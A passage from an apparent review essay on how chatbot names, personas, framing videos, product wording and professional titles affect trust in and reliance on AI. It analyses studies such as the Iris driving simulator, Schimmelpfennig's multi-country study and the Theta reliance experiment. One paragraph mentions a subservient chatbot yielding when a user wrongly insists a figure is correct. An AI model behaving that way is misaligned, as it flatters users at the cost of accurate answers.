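Most experiments change the name together with something else. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) compared a chatbot called "Jamie", pictured as a cartoon human silhouette, with one called "AI-Bot-002", pictured as a robot. It treated emotional language and emojis as separate features but always changed the name and picture together. *Living up to the chatbot hype* (2018) grouped the name with language style. PsyPost reported an experiment in which the chatbot with a human name was also introduced as a human. People opened up to it more but did not rate it as significantly more trustworthy, and the false introduction may have influenced their responses more than the name did.

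Even a name alone suggests things about its bearer. "Iris" suggests a woman and perhaps an age and a country, while "Jamie" suggests less. A test of the effect of naming itself would need many names, because a result from one name might not hold for others.

The studies that come closest to testing the effect of a name alone used objects other than chatbots. Schorn, Horchler and Oberhofer, in *Anthropomorphism and the influence of naming of objects*, compared devices with no name, a brand name, a proper name chosen in advance, or a proper name the participant chose. The self-chosen name produced more anthropomorphism than at least one of the other three conditions, which is weak support for an effect of naming in general. Zimmermann (2020) ran an experiment with 138 people on giving an autonomous product a nickname.

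Stoner, Loken and Stadler Blank (2018) argue that naming a product takes time, effort and ideas, so people come to feel that it is partly theirs and therefore rate it more highly. A user who names her own chatbot could like it better for this reason, without seeing any more of a mind in it. This would not apply to most users, because the developer chose the name. Personifying a thing may also lead people to name it. Brédart (2021), in *The Influence of Anthropomorphism on Giving Personal Names to Objects*, examined that possibility by asking 130 people whether they had attributed psychological characteristics to the objects they had named.

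No experiment appears to have changed only a chatbot's name and measured how much people trust it or how many of its wrong answers they accept. Such an experiment would not be hard to run, because *The Decision to Verify* (2026) already has most of the design. Its participants look up answers with either a warm or a neutral chatbot, and the researchers record whether each person picks the chatbot's answer and whether that answer is right. An experimenter could keep the chatbot's replies identical, leave it nameless for half the participants, and give it one of a dozen names for the rest. Until then, researchers have to infer the effect of a name from experiments that change several cues at once.

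### Social rules for computers

Research on social cues in computers goes back to the 1990s, when Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that "computers are social actors", meaning that people automatically apply social rules to computers without believing that the machine is a person. Human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so praise from a computer sets off the same reactions as praise from a person. *Talking body* (2024) lists findings from this research, including that people viewed a computer more positively when it was labelled a "teammate" and that they preferred computers that flattered them.

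The 1994 politeness experiment is the best test of the idea because its computer had so few human features. The computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test, told everyone they had got the same eight questions right, and displayed messages praising its own teaching. Some participants then rated it on the same computer, and others on an identical one in the next room. People tend to rate an interviewer more kindly when that interviewer asks for the rating, and the results followed that pattern. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, with about ten people in each group.

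In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 participants, using the original scripts, and found an average of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar attributes this to novelty wearing off, since hardly anyone in the early 1990s had seen a computer behave socially and now everyone has. If that is right, people will also stop treating chatbots as social actors once they get used to them.

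Another possible explanation, which Heyselaar mentions, is that people now assume computers are connected, so participants may have been polite on both machines. The two scores of 5.7 fit this explanation because they are close to the polite score from 1994, though comparing averages across two groups of students almost thirty years apart is not strong evidence. The original result may also have been partly luck, since large differences in samples of about twenty people often shrink or vanish when someone repeats the study with more people. The replication tested only politeness, not the findings on flattery and teammates.

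Researchers disagree about what this means for newer machines. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects the social rules to hold for chatbots, because they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. *One size fits all?* reports that people treated robots less considerately than they treat humans, even after the researchers adapted the task for robots. Neither paper settles the question for a chatbot with a persona. The computer in both politeness experiments had no name, picture or voice, and it called itself "this computer", never "I". Heyselaar's result suggests that interaction alone no longer makes people polite to a machine, so researchers have to show which added cues, if any, still produce a social response.

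### Iris and Frank

According to *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), research has consistently shown that human-like names, faces and conversational styles make people trust AI agents more. The results of individual experiments are often more complicated. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The third had the same car, but it was called Iris, the researchers referred to it as female, and a recorded human voice delivered a version of the script.

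People credited Iris with more of a mind than the nameless self-driving car (a difference of 0.65 standard deviations), and Iris scored 0.48 higher on a combined measure of trust. But self-reported trust did not differ significantly between the two cars (*p* = 0.14). The difference on the combined measure came from how people reacted to a crash near the end of the drive. People with Iris had a smaller rise in heart rate and looked less startled on video, which the researchers counted as signs of trust. These two signs were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.28, and people may have been calmer because they trusted the car or because they found its voice soothing.

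The measure of anthropomorphism also overlaps with trust, as some other questionnaires do. Participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route, all of which are part of driving well.

People blamed the nameless self-driving car for the crash more than they blamed an ordinary car, but they blamed Iris 0.44 standard deviations less than the nameless one. Another vehicle caused the crash, and almost nobody could have avoided it. The blame score also covered the car's designers and the company behind it, so a friendly persona may protect the manufacturer as well as the machine. A name does not always attract blame, and people may give a machine that seems thoughtful the benefit of the doubt when the fault lies elsewhere. ALEX-3 made its budget errors itself, so a crash that Iris caused would be a closer comparison, but Waytz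 and colleagues did not test one.

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, came a little closer to separating a name from the rest of a persona. They asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot, and then hit it with a mallet. Some first read that the robot was named Frank, was friendly but easily distracted, and had red as his favourite colour. Others read about an unnamed "object" that had been around the lab for months, had recently got out of the building and had been "behaving oddly ever since", and the rest read nothing.

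People hesitated for an average of 3.53 seconds with no story, 5.44 seconds with Frank and 6.06 seconds with the unnamed object. The two stories did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that a name and a personality add anything to a history. But the unnamed object was described rather like a creature with plans, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the name. The increase with each story was also only just significant. The stories mattered most when the robot stood still (6.45 seconds with a story and 2.58 without), perhaps because the moving toy fell short of its description. People who scored high on a test of compassion for others hesitated longer, which suggests sympathy and not just reluctance to break something, though sympathy for a robot is very different from trust in what it says.

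### Schimmelpfennig's ten-country study

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest test of a human-like chatbot, with 3,500 people across two studies. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted in their own languages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and it had instructions not to claim to be human.

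Afterwards, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% as conscious. But when the researchers asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More people mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). This supports the worry that questionnaires about minds partly create the beliefs they record. It also suggests that timing and turn-taking do more than a name to make a chatbot seem human, although people may not notice everything that influences them.

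The second study tested what happens when developers make a chatbot more human-like. It involved 2,400 people, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The researchers varied two sets of features, each of which could be low or high, giving four versions of the chatbot:

| Factor | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Robot emoji, neutral tone, fast and consistent replies | Human emoji, the name Alex or a local equivalent, informal tone, varied delays and reply lengths |
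| Sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic, with follow-up questions and a style matched to the user's |

Raising both factors, design and sociability, increased ratings of human-likeness by 0.386 on a five-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation. Design alone added 0.204 and sociability alone added 0.181, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two. Ratings of most of the ten traits in the questionnaire also rose, but ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly.

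People also sent more messages to the most human-like version than to the least (a difference of 0.25 standard deviations). But in a trust game with 100 points at stake, convertible into a cash bonus, the two versions received almost exactly the same amount (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations). Self-reported trust did not rise significantly across the whole sample either.

This is good evidence against a large effect on trust, since the researchers could rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more. They could still have missed a smaller effect, and the chain from framing to trust would probably produce a small one. If each of its two steps has an effect of 0.3, framing would raise trust by only about 0.1 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.3).

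The game also measures only one sort of trust, the willingness to give points to the chatbot. Participants learned that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points, and a pleasant manner gave them no reason to hand any over. They never had to judge whether an answer was right, so the study does not measure overreliance. Someone who kept all 100 points could still rely on the chatbot for incorrect information, such as a wrong dosage.

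Brazilians who used a more human-like chatbot were more inclined to use it again, see it as a possible friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with the human-like design but without the warmth made people less inclined to do all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people familiar with human-like machines may expect more from them and notice more quickly when something is fake.

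The informal tone is another possible explanation. Japanese marks politeness in its grammar, and a stranger who speaks casually without being warm can seem rude. The Japanese participants may have disliked Alex's tone more than its resemblance to a person. In fact, the version with both factors raised did not make the chatbot seem significantly more human in Japan, Egypt or India. The increase was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, so the paper's claim that human-like design reliably increased anthropomorphism across all the countries is too strong.

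These national results are tentative. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, enough to detect differences of about 0.4 standard deviations but not much smaller ones. The paper makes 108 comparisons (three versions against the baseline, on six outcomes, in six countries), and about five would look significant by chance alone. The researchers call this part exploratory.

Their experiment had other limits. The conversations were short, text-only and about mundane topics, so they provide little evidence about worried patients or people who have talked to the same persona for a year. Every version ran on GPT-4o, which writes in a sociable tone even when instructed to be neutral, and a comparison with a truly mechanical system might have produced larger effects. The team wrote an analysis plan in advance but never formally registered it because of an upload problem. Three of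 the four authors work for Google, which sells chatbots, and the fourth did the research while there. The data and code are public, so others can check the analysis.

### Meaning well and knowing the answer

One reason trust did not change may be that an AI can seem more human without seeming more competent. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 270 American Reddit users to judge an AI assistant built into the platform. After the researchers controlled for how intelligent users thought the assistant was, those who saw it as more human also saw it as more benevolent, but did not reliably rate it as more able or more honest. The researchers measured human-likeness but did not vary it, so the link may not be causal. The result still fits the unchanged competence ratings in the six-country experiment.

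Believing that ALEX-3 means well gives people no reason to stop checking its arithmetic, but it could make them forget the company behind the system, as Keane worried. People in the trust game were told explicitly that the chatbot was acting in its own interest, information that users of a commercial persona usually lack.

A persona can lower trust through the first-person claims a chatbot makes. *CompanionSim* (2026) looked at how Americans rated chatbots that behaved in various human-like ways. Chatbots that made claims about a relationship with the user scored lower on likability, human-likeness, emotional trust and trust in their competence. Claims about personal relationships or about the chatbot's own reasoning also lowered both kinds of trust. So a chatbot may not benefit from saying "I've thought hard about this", perhaps because people know it cannot back up the claim.

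Chatbots that described themselves as AI or added disclaimers also lost likability and trust in their competence. Saying "I" in passing may be harmless, while claiming or denying humanity makes people wonder what the chatbot is when they had not been thinking about it. Differences between users were much larger than these effects would suggest. More frequent AI use was strongly associated with greater trust in the chatbots' competence (a standardised coefficient of 0.51), though people who trust AI presumably also choose to use it more.

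### Designing a character

Developers usually create a persona by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. They might ask for a patient tutor who uses short sentences and never scolds. Even a brief description leads the model to adopt a whole manner learned from its training text, including word choice, jokes and the amount of hedging. A voice adds an accent, a pitch and an apparent age, so it always suggests a particular kind of person. The voices that OpenAI released for ChatGPT in September 2024 had names and short descriptions. "Vale", with a standard British accent, was "bright and inquisitive", while "Arbor", whose accent was closer to working-class London, was "easygoing".

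Stereotypes about people therefore affect how users hear a machine. An accent that sounds professional and competent in one country may sound snobbish in another, and a cheerful American voice annoys some listeners before it gives them any information. Like Layton's point about convention, this is a reason to doubt that one persona would have the same effect in Brazil and Japan, even with a local name.

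Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, let 60 participants adjust a chatbot's personality with eight five-position sliders, for traits such as decency, vibrancy, neuroticism and subservience. The software added the current settings to the prompt with every message. Participants talked to the chatbot about stress before a deadline, a nightmare, and a difficult team at work. They reported seeing it as more human and trusting it more.

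All the participants had the sliders, so the increase could come from the personality they settled on, the pleasure of choosing it or having control. Stoner and colleagues' idea about ownership would predict the same result. The question has practical relevance because ChatGPT has offered a choice of personalities since the release of GPT-5. In its notes for that release, OpenAI compared the experience to "chatting with a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence". This description combines warmth and expertise in one character, although evidence from Mao and colleagues suggests that people can judge them separately.

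A slider that makes a chatbot more subservient could change the content of its answers as well as their tone, because a more subservient chatbot may give way when a user wrongly insists that a figure is correct. The same is true to some extent of warmth. In the six-country experiment, the more human-like chatbots wrote longer messages although nobody had told them to. A developer can display the name "Alex" at the top of the screen without changing the model's output, but a personality written into the prompt may change its accuracy. If people then rely on the chatbot more or less than before, they may be responding to its personality or to the quality of its answers, and an experimenter can separate the two only by holding the answers fixed.

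## Telling people the AI is a companion, a tool or a machine

An experimenter can keep an AI system and its answers the same and change only what people hear about it beforehand. Developers and journalists do much the same when they introduce a chatbot as a friend, a productivity tool or a program that predicts words. Chen and colleagues tested these three descriptions in two experiments, one on what people believe about language models and one on how they use a model's answers.

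### Three videos about one technology

In November 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults, none of whom knew much about AI, to watch one of three short videos or no video. The videos had the same narrator and similar introductions, and all explained that language models learn from huge amounts of text. They differed mainly in one section, based loosely on Dennett's three stances. The machine video explained how a model gives each possible next word a probability and picks one of the most likely. The tool video listed uses such as summarising text and gave tips on writing clear requests. The companion video compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". It showed the model as a robot, while the other two showed it as a labelled box.

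Everyone then rated how far language models possess forty mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. Cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, averaged 5.00 after the companion video and 4.47 in the other groups. A second set, which the researchers call "emotional" although it includes having intentions and free will, averaged 2.15 and 1.62. The video did not change ratings of physical capacities such as feeling tired. It therefore led people to attribute more agency to language models, but from a very low starting point, and most viewers still doubted that a language model has intentions.

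Some viewers may have repeated what they had just heard. The effect persisted when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, which counts against this. But the narrator also ended by calling language models "social and intelligent beings", and participants could have guessed what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

People who watched the machine or tool video held these beliefs about as strongly as people who watched no video. Explaining next-word prediction apparently did little to weaken the beliefs, perhaps because few people thought the models had much of an inner life to begin with.

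Trust followed a different pattern, averaging 4.77 after the tool video and 4.31 after the companion video, with the other two groups in between. If seeing more agency in a machine makes people trust it more, the companion group should have reported the most trust, but it reported the least. The only reliable difference was between the tool and companion groups, so the result does not show that presenting a chatbot as a companion lowers trust. The tool video also taught people how to get better answers, and its viewers were more confident that they could make a model do what they wanted than people who saw no video (5.39 against 4.70). It ended with a line about getting reliable information, while the companion video ended by raising the question of when to trust language models. Either difference could have affected the trust ratings without changing anyone's view of the machine's mind.

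### From belief to behaviour

The second experiment, in August 2025, had 604 new participants. They watched the same videos or none, and answered eight difficult questions with two options each, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with a prepared answer from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contained contradictions. One answer included the claims that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, that the government has completely banned diving there, and that licensed companies run diving tours.

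The companion video again led people to attribute greater mental capacities to language models, and the effect was about as large as it had been nine months earlier. But the video made little difference to how often people chose Theta's answer. They chose it 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 75.8% with no video, 75.1% after the machine video and 74.4% after the tool video, and these differences were not significant.

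The result rules out a large effect of the videos on reliance, but not a small one. People who credited language models with more cognitive capacity agreed with Theta more often, with about 18% higher odds of agreement for each extra point on the scale. The companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point in the first experiment. If higher ratings cause more agreement, that increase would raise the odds by about 9%, and agreement from 75% to about 76.6%. The experiment could not have detected such a change, because the margin of error for each group was around five percentage points. Causation may also run the other way, since some participants rated the capacities after working with Theta, and those who found its answers convincing may have credited it with more intelligence.

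Ratings of the "emotional" capacities did not predict agreement. In this experiment, those capacities were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, which are closer to agency than memory or computation. Reliance was associated with believing that language models are clever, rather than that they act on their own intentions. This is a problem for the argument that social framing causes overreliance by making people see the AI as an agent.

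People who watched the machine video followed 57% of Theta's self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups, but they followed consistent answers about as often as everyone else (87% against 85%). They seem to have become more alert to contradictions without becoming more suspicious in general. This did not necessarily help them, because half of the self-contradictory answers were correct and they had no way to check which. Across all groups, accuracy was about 45% whether or not Theta contradicted itself. The same alertness might be more useful outside the experiment, where people who notice a contradiction can look up the answer.

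Participants would have scored 50% by copying Theta every time. They did worse because they accepted about 80% of its wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, a difference just short of statistical significance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers often matched what people already believed. If so, people sometimes agreed with Theta without relying on it, and a video about what Theta is could hardly have changed that.

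### Human-like wording in product descriptions

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether human-like wording in short descriptions, like those in advertisements and news stories, makes people trust an AI product. The 954 participants chose between two fictional products in each of eight categories, including drones, health advice and personal assistants. One description in each pair used human-like language, such as the verbs "know", "decide" or "tell", and the other avoided it. The researchers randomized which product got the human-like description.

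When people chose the product they would trust more for their own use, they picked the one with human-like wording in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51%. This was not significantly different from half, and with so many choices, any average effect must be small.

The effect varied between products. People chose one recommender system, "re-Commender", 70% of the time when its description was human-like and 58% of the time when its rival's was. Human-like wording also helped personal assistants. It made people less likely to choose drones in the first of the two studies but made little difference in the second, which used another type of human-like language. A user might like a shopping assistant that "knows" her taste but not a drone that "chooses" where to look. With eight categories and many comparisons, though, some differences would appear by chance.

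Participants' comments suggest that many were thinking about something else. Some distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less damage, such as a system that recommended hobbies over one that dealt with money. Others preferred a product because they assumed a human was in charge of it, even when the description did not mention one. Since nobody used the products, these choices reflect only first impressions, which experience may strengthen or change.

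### Expectations that colour and expectations that disappoint

Psychologists have two competing theories of what happens when someone with high expectations starts using a system. According to *assimilation* theory, people interpret what happens in line with what they expected, so a flattering description improves their opinion of the same performance. According to *contrast* theory, people judge the system by the gap between what they expected and what they got, so a flattering description sets a standard that the system may not meet. If a travel chatbot takes three attempts to find a cheap flight, a customer who expected an expert might think it was being thorough (assimilation) or that an expert should have found the flight the first time (contrast).

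*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) compared the two theories using a travel-planning chatbot. The chatbot was actually a trained person who typed neutral replies without knowing which description each participant had read. Some of the 140 participants read that the bot was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", both of which suggest competence. Others read "toddler" or "inexperienced teenager", and a control group read no comparison. All ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 5.

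| Rating | Low-competence description | High-competence description |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected beforehand | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

Descriptions that promised less led to better ratings, as contrast theory predicts. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people are less forgiving of mistakes by a system they expect to be competent. But people who expected competence were not disappointed on average. Their usability ratings also rose, from 3.10 to 3.58. The hidden humans exceeded both high and low expectations, and exceeded the low ones by more. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that exceeding expectations raises ratings than that disappointment lowers them. Testing the effect of disappointment would have required a chatbot that performed worse than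 people expected.

Much of the benefit may also have come from the toddler description. In a follow-up with about 20 people per description, those who expected a toddler were the most willing to keep using the bot (4.42, compared with 3.35 for the trained professional). The four other descriptions, from a middle schooler to the professional, did not differ significantly. People may have been amused as well as impressed by the odd idea of a toddler booking flights.

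A modest description also makes people less likely to try a system and discover that it is better than they expected. When another 80 people rated how likely they were to try each system, those described as competent scored 2.95 and the others 1.50. A company that needs new customers therefore has a reason to promise a lot, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, even if a more modest description would leave existing customers happier.

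Expecting warmth had different effects from expecting competence. People who expected a warm chatbot talked to it for about four minutes longer and were more willing to cooperate with it (4.23 against 3.85). This partly fits assimilation theory, because they behaved as if the description were true. But they did not rate the chatbot as significantly warmer afterwards, so the description seems to have changed their behaviour more than how they judged its replies. The researchers did not measure trust or overreliance.

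### The same chatbot, caring or manipulative

A 2023 experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu, Ed Finn and Pattie Maes gives stronger support to assimilation. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 310 people spent about half an hour with a mental health chatbot before deciding whether to recommend it to a friend. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about their well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. In the first group, 88% believed what they had been told, as did 79% of the second, but only 44% of the third group believed that the chatbot was malicious. People told that it cared also rated its mental health advice more highly.

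Liu suggests that warning people made them form their own opinion. People also have more reason to check a stranger's claim that a chatbot is out to deceive them than to check a kind description of it. Half an hour of polite replies would then have given participants little evidence of malice.

The descriptions also changed the conversations. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively, its replies became more positive in turn, and the difference grew as they talked. In ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, Finn describes the reverse, where starting out suspicious makes trust very hard to regain.

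This feedback makes the higher ratings harder to interpret. People in a given version of the experiment all used the same chatbot but did not all get the same replies. Someone who expected care, wrote warmly and got warm answers may have rated the conversation accurately. In the travel experiment, the hidden humans had instructions to stay neutral, and the words used in the chats did not differ significantly between the groups. The change in ratings there is therefore easier to attribute to expectations.

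Half of the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and the other half to a version of ELIZA. MIT News reports that the effects were stronger with GPT-3, while Scientific American reports that the expectation effect did not appear with ELIZA. Either result would fit the feedback explanation, because GPT-3 can adapt to a user's tone more convincingly than ELIZA, which follows fixed rules. Current chatbots adapt far better than GPT-3 did, so a description could influence a conversation even more today, though developers have trained them to stay helpful with hostile users.

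### Help from an AI that does not exist

Pataranutaporn told ASU News that the placebo effect inspired the study. Patients may feel better after taking a sugar pill because they expect it to work. Researchers can test for a similar effect by telling people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI, so that a system's replies can't influence the results.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to unscramble words. They told participants that an AI would read their stress from a webcam and adjust the difficulty to help them perform at their best, but nothing adjusted the puzzles. In the second experiment, 75 people solved 40 puzzles with this imaginary help and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with the AI and 21 without, but they solved just over 24 either way. Afterwards, they still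 rated their performance more highly for the puzzles they had done with the "AI".

People's forecast of 24 was right when they believed they had AI help, so the belief did not make them overestimate themselves. Instead, they underestimated how well they would do on the puzzles they did alone. Someone who makes this mistake could credit a tool for her own work and keep paying for it.

People whose expectations rose most with the AI also tended to solve more puzzles with it (a correlation of 0.28). Kosch and colleagues take this as partial support for an effect on performance. The direct comparison is better evidence, and it showed that telling people about the AI raised their expectations but not their average score. The correlation may instead reflect how the first set of puzzles went, since everyone stated their expectations for the second set after finishing the first.

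Other placebo studies have found different effects on performance. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), people who were told that a fake AI system would make them perform poorly still performed better and responded faster with it. A short description may have little effect on someone who already believes that AI helps. The same could be true of a persona or warning label on a product from a famous company.

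*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) tested sham AI support in a pointing task with 28 participants. "AI washing" means marketing a product as AI when it contains little or none. Participants expected to do much better with the sham AI, but their ratings after the task did not differ between conditions. Most still reported noticing some kind of AI support and generally liked it.

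### What users can find out for themselves

Whether expectations colour an experience or lead to disappointment may depend on how easily people can test them. People moving a pointer could see at once whether it reached the target, and the supposed AI lost its advantage in their ratings. People planning a trip could tell whether a chatbot had found a suitable hotel, and they judged it against what they had expected. A claim that a chatbot cares is much harder to test, and most people who heard it continued to believe it.

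The second experiment by Chen and colleagues also fits this pattern. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who worked through Theta's answers before rating language models rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who had not yet seen the answers. Ratings of emotional capacities did not show this drop. Self-contradictory answers are evidence that a model reasons poorly, but they are not evidence about whether it has feelings.

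The word puzzles are a partial exception. In their first experiment, Kosch and colleagues falsely told one group that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. These participants could have checked this as they went along, but they still agreed more than the control group that the difficulty had adapted well (4.30 against 3.54 on a seven-point scale). Easy puzzles sometimes followed mistakes by chance, and people may have noticed those and overlooked the rest.

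## Titles, credentials and sacred identities

A title is a claim to a recognised standing. If a health app calls its chatbot "Dr Maya", the name identifies the speaker and the title gives patients a reason to accept its answers. A developer may give a chatbot any name, but a title can be false because it refers to something outside the conversation, such as a medical degree or an ordination.

### What stands behind a title

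Patients have good reasons to defer to a doctor they have never met. The doctor has trained under supervision and passed examinations. A patient who is harmed can sue, and a licensing body can bar a dangerous doctor from practicing. Most patients cannot judge medical advice for themselves, so they rely partly on these safeguards.

A chatbot called "doctor" meets only part of the training condition. It has learned from a great deal of medical text and may answer exam questions very well, but it has not treated patients under supervision. A patient might be able to sue the company behind it, but the chatbot itself faces no penalty, and no medical board can strike it off. Unless a law restricts the title, the developer decides whether the chatbot keeps it and can give the same title to a replacement the next day.

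"Therapist" and "adviser" guarantee less than "doctor", since in many places people can use them without a licence. A chatbot with either title therefore falls short of a lower standard. "Father" is different because a Catholic priest gets his standing from ordination, not from what he knows. A chatbot that knew all of Catholic theology would still not be a priest, whereas one that diagnosed every illness correctly would deserve much of the confidence that "doctor" encourages.

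### A planner, a forum and an AI give the same advice

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, tested the effect of a professional's title separately from that of writing style. They wrote advice on eight money decisions, each in three styles. The AI style was neutral and full of if–then reasoning, the planner style appealed to financial principles and long-term goals, and the forum style drew on personal experience. For each decision, all three versions gave the same facts, figures and recommendation. Each of 285 American adults rated four pieces of advice, which carried the correct label, a false label or none. The labels were "AI Financial Assistant", "Certified Financial Planner" and "Online Community Forum".

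Even when the advice had no label, people rated the planner style above the AI style on eight of ten measures. The largest gap (0.60 standard deviations) was in how well the advice seemed to fit the person's situation. A chatbot can therefore gain some of a planner's credibility by writing like one, without claiming to be one.

False labels raised ratings of the AI-style advice by 0.42 standard deviations, both for fit and for overall quality. The false label was sometimes the planner and sometimes the forum, and the main analysis combines them, so it does not isolate the effect of the planner's title. The correct AI label also raised fit ratings, by 0.40 standard deviations, so much of the increase in fit ratings under false labels may come from having any label at all. False labels did not significantly raise stated trust or willingness to follow the advice.

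When the researchers looked at the planner label alone, it raised ratings of AI-style advice by 0.47 on both fit and quality. But only about half of the 93 people in the false-label group saw AI-style advice with a planner label, and the researchers present the comparison as descriptive.

A second paper on the same participants, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), estimates the effect of each label across all three styles. The planner label raised ratings of the source's knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations, of the advice's quality by 0.25 and of people's willingness to follow it by 0.21. The AI label had no significant effect on any of these. The forum label raised willingness to follow the advice by 0.19, nearly as much as the planner label, although a forum has no credentials. The planner label stands out more clearly on perceived knowledge, the rating a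 credential ought to affect.

Kapadia and colleagues also suggest that people scrutinise advice labelled as AI and defer to advice labelled as expert. They suggest this because differences between styles of advice showed up more often under the AI label. But a formal test in their second paper found no sign that a label's effect depended on the style of the advice.

### Why "AI" lowers trust in some comparisons and not in others

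Medical studies have found a clearer penalty for AI. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,280 people read the same answers to patients' questions about topics such as giving up smoking and acid reflux. Each participant was told that the answers had been written by a doctor, an AI, or a doctor and an AI working together. In the first experiment, people rated the doctor's answers 0.28 standard deviations more reliable than the AI's and 0.27 more empathetic. In the second, people were also less willing to follow the advice if they believed AI had played any part in it.

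The joint label was the accurate one, since ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a doctor had edited and checked them. It did no better than the AI-only label. The advice was sound, so people who rejected it because of the label would have been relying on it too little.

Every participant saw a label, so comparing the doctor and AI labels cannot show whether "AI" lowered trust or "doctor" raised it. Trust was still lower when the label named both, which suggests that "AI" was at least partly responsible. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* supports this with a comparison group that saw no mention of AI. Its 1,276 participants rated a doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 on average when AI was not mentioned, and between 3.61 and 3.66 when the doctor used it. The rating fell even when the doctor used AI for administration, which doubts about a machine's medical judgement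 cannot easily explain.

Disclosing the use of AI can put people off the professional more than the advice. In the experiments reported in *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, telling viewers that AI had generated a video did not significantly change whether they intended to follow its instructions. But people who knew this were less willing to return to the same dentist than those who had watched a real person. They may have felt that the dentist had not made enough effort for them.

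Reis and colleagues similarly suggest that the word "doctor" may imply care and respect, while using AI may seem dehumanising. Labels did not affect how easy people found the answers to understand, which counts against a general dislike of anything to do with AI. Another possible explanation is "uniqueness neglect", the belief that AI ignores what is particular about each person. This fits poorly with the financial experiment, where correctly labelling advice as AI made it seem better suited to the person's situation. People may worry more about being treated as a standard case when ill than when choosing travel insurance.

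Trust in AI also depends on whom people compare it with. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a charitable donation with either ChatGPT or another participant, who had no credentials. People rated the AI 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that AI advisers persuaded people to accept their answer to a reasoning question 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human participants.

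These results suggest that many people rank AI below a qualified professional but above a stranger. The comparison with strangers is harder to interpret, because the AI's advice also differed from the humans' advice and was much longer. In the donation study, the AI averaged 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted health information more when a language model had written it, but also when its label named a human professional. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, people saw the most empathy in answers that a chatbot had written and a doctor had supposedly signed. A company that put a doctor's name on a chatbot's replies could therefore benefit from both the chatbot's writing and the doctor's name.

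Titles can influence experts too. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* reports that licensed mental health clinicians did no better than chance at telling AI advice from an expert's, yet gave higher ratings to whatever they believed an expert had written. This is weaker evidence for the effect of a title, because the clinicians guessed the author themselves and may have assumed that the better answers came from experts.

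### Giving the title to the chatbot

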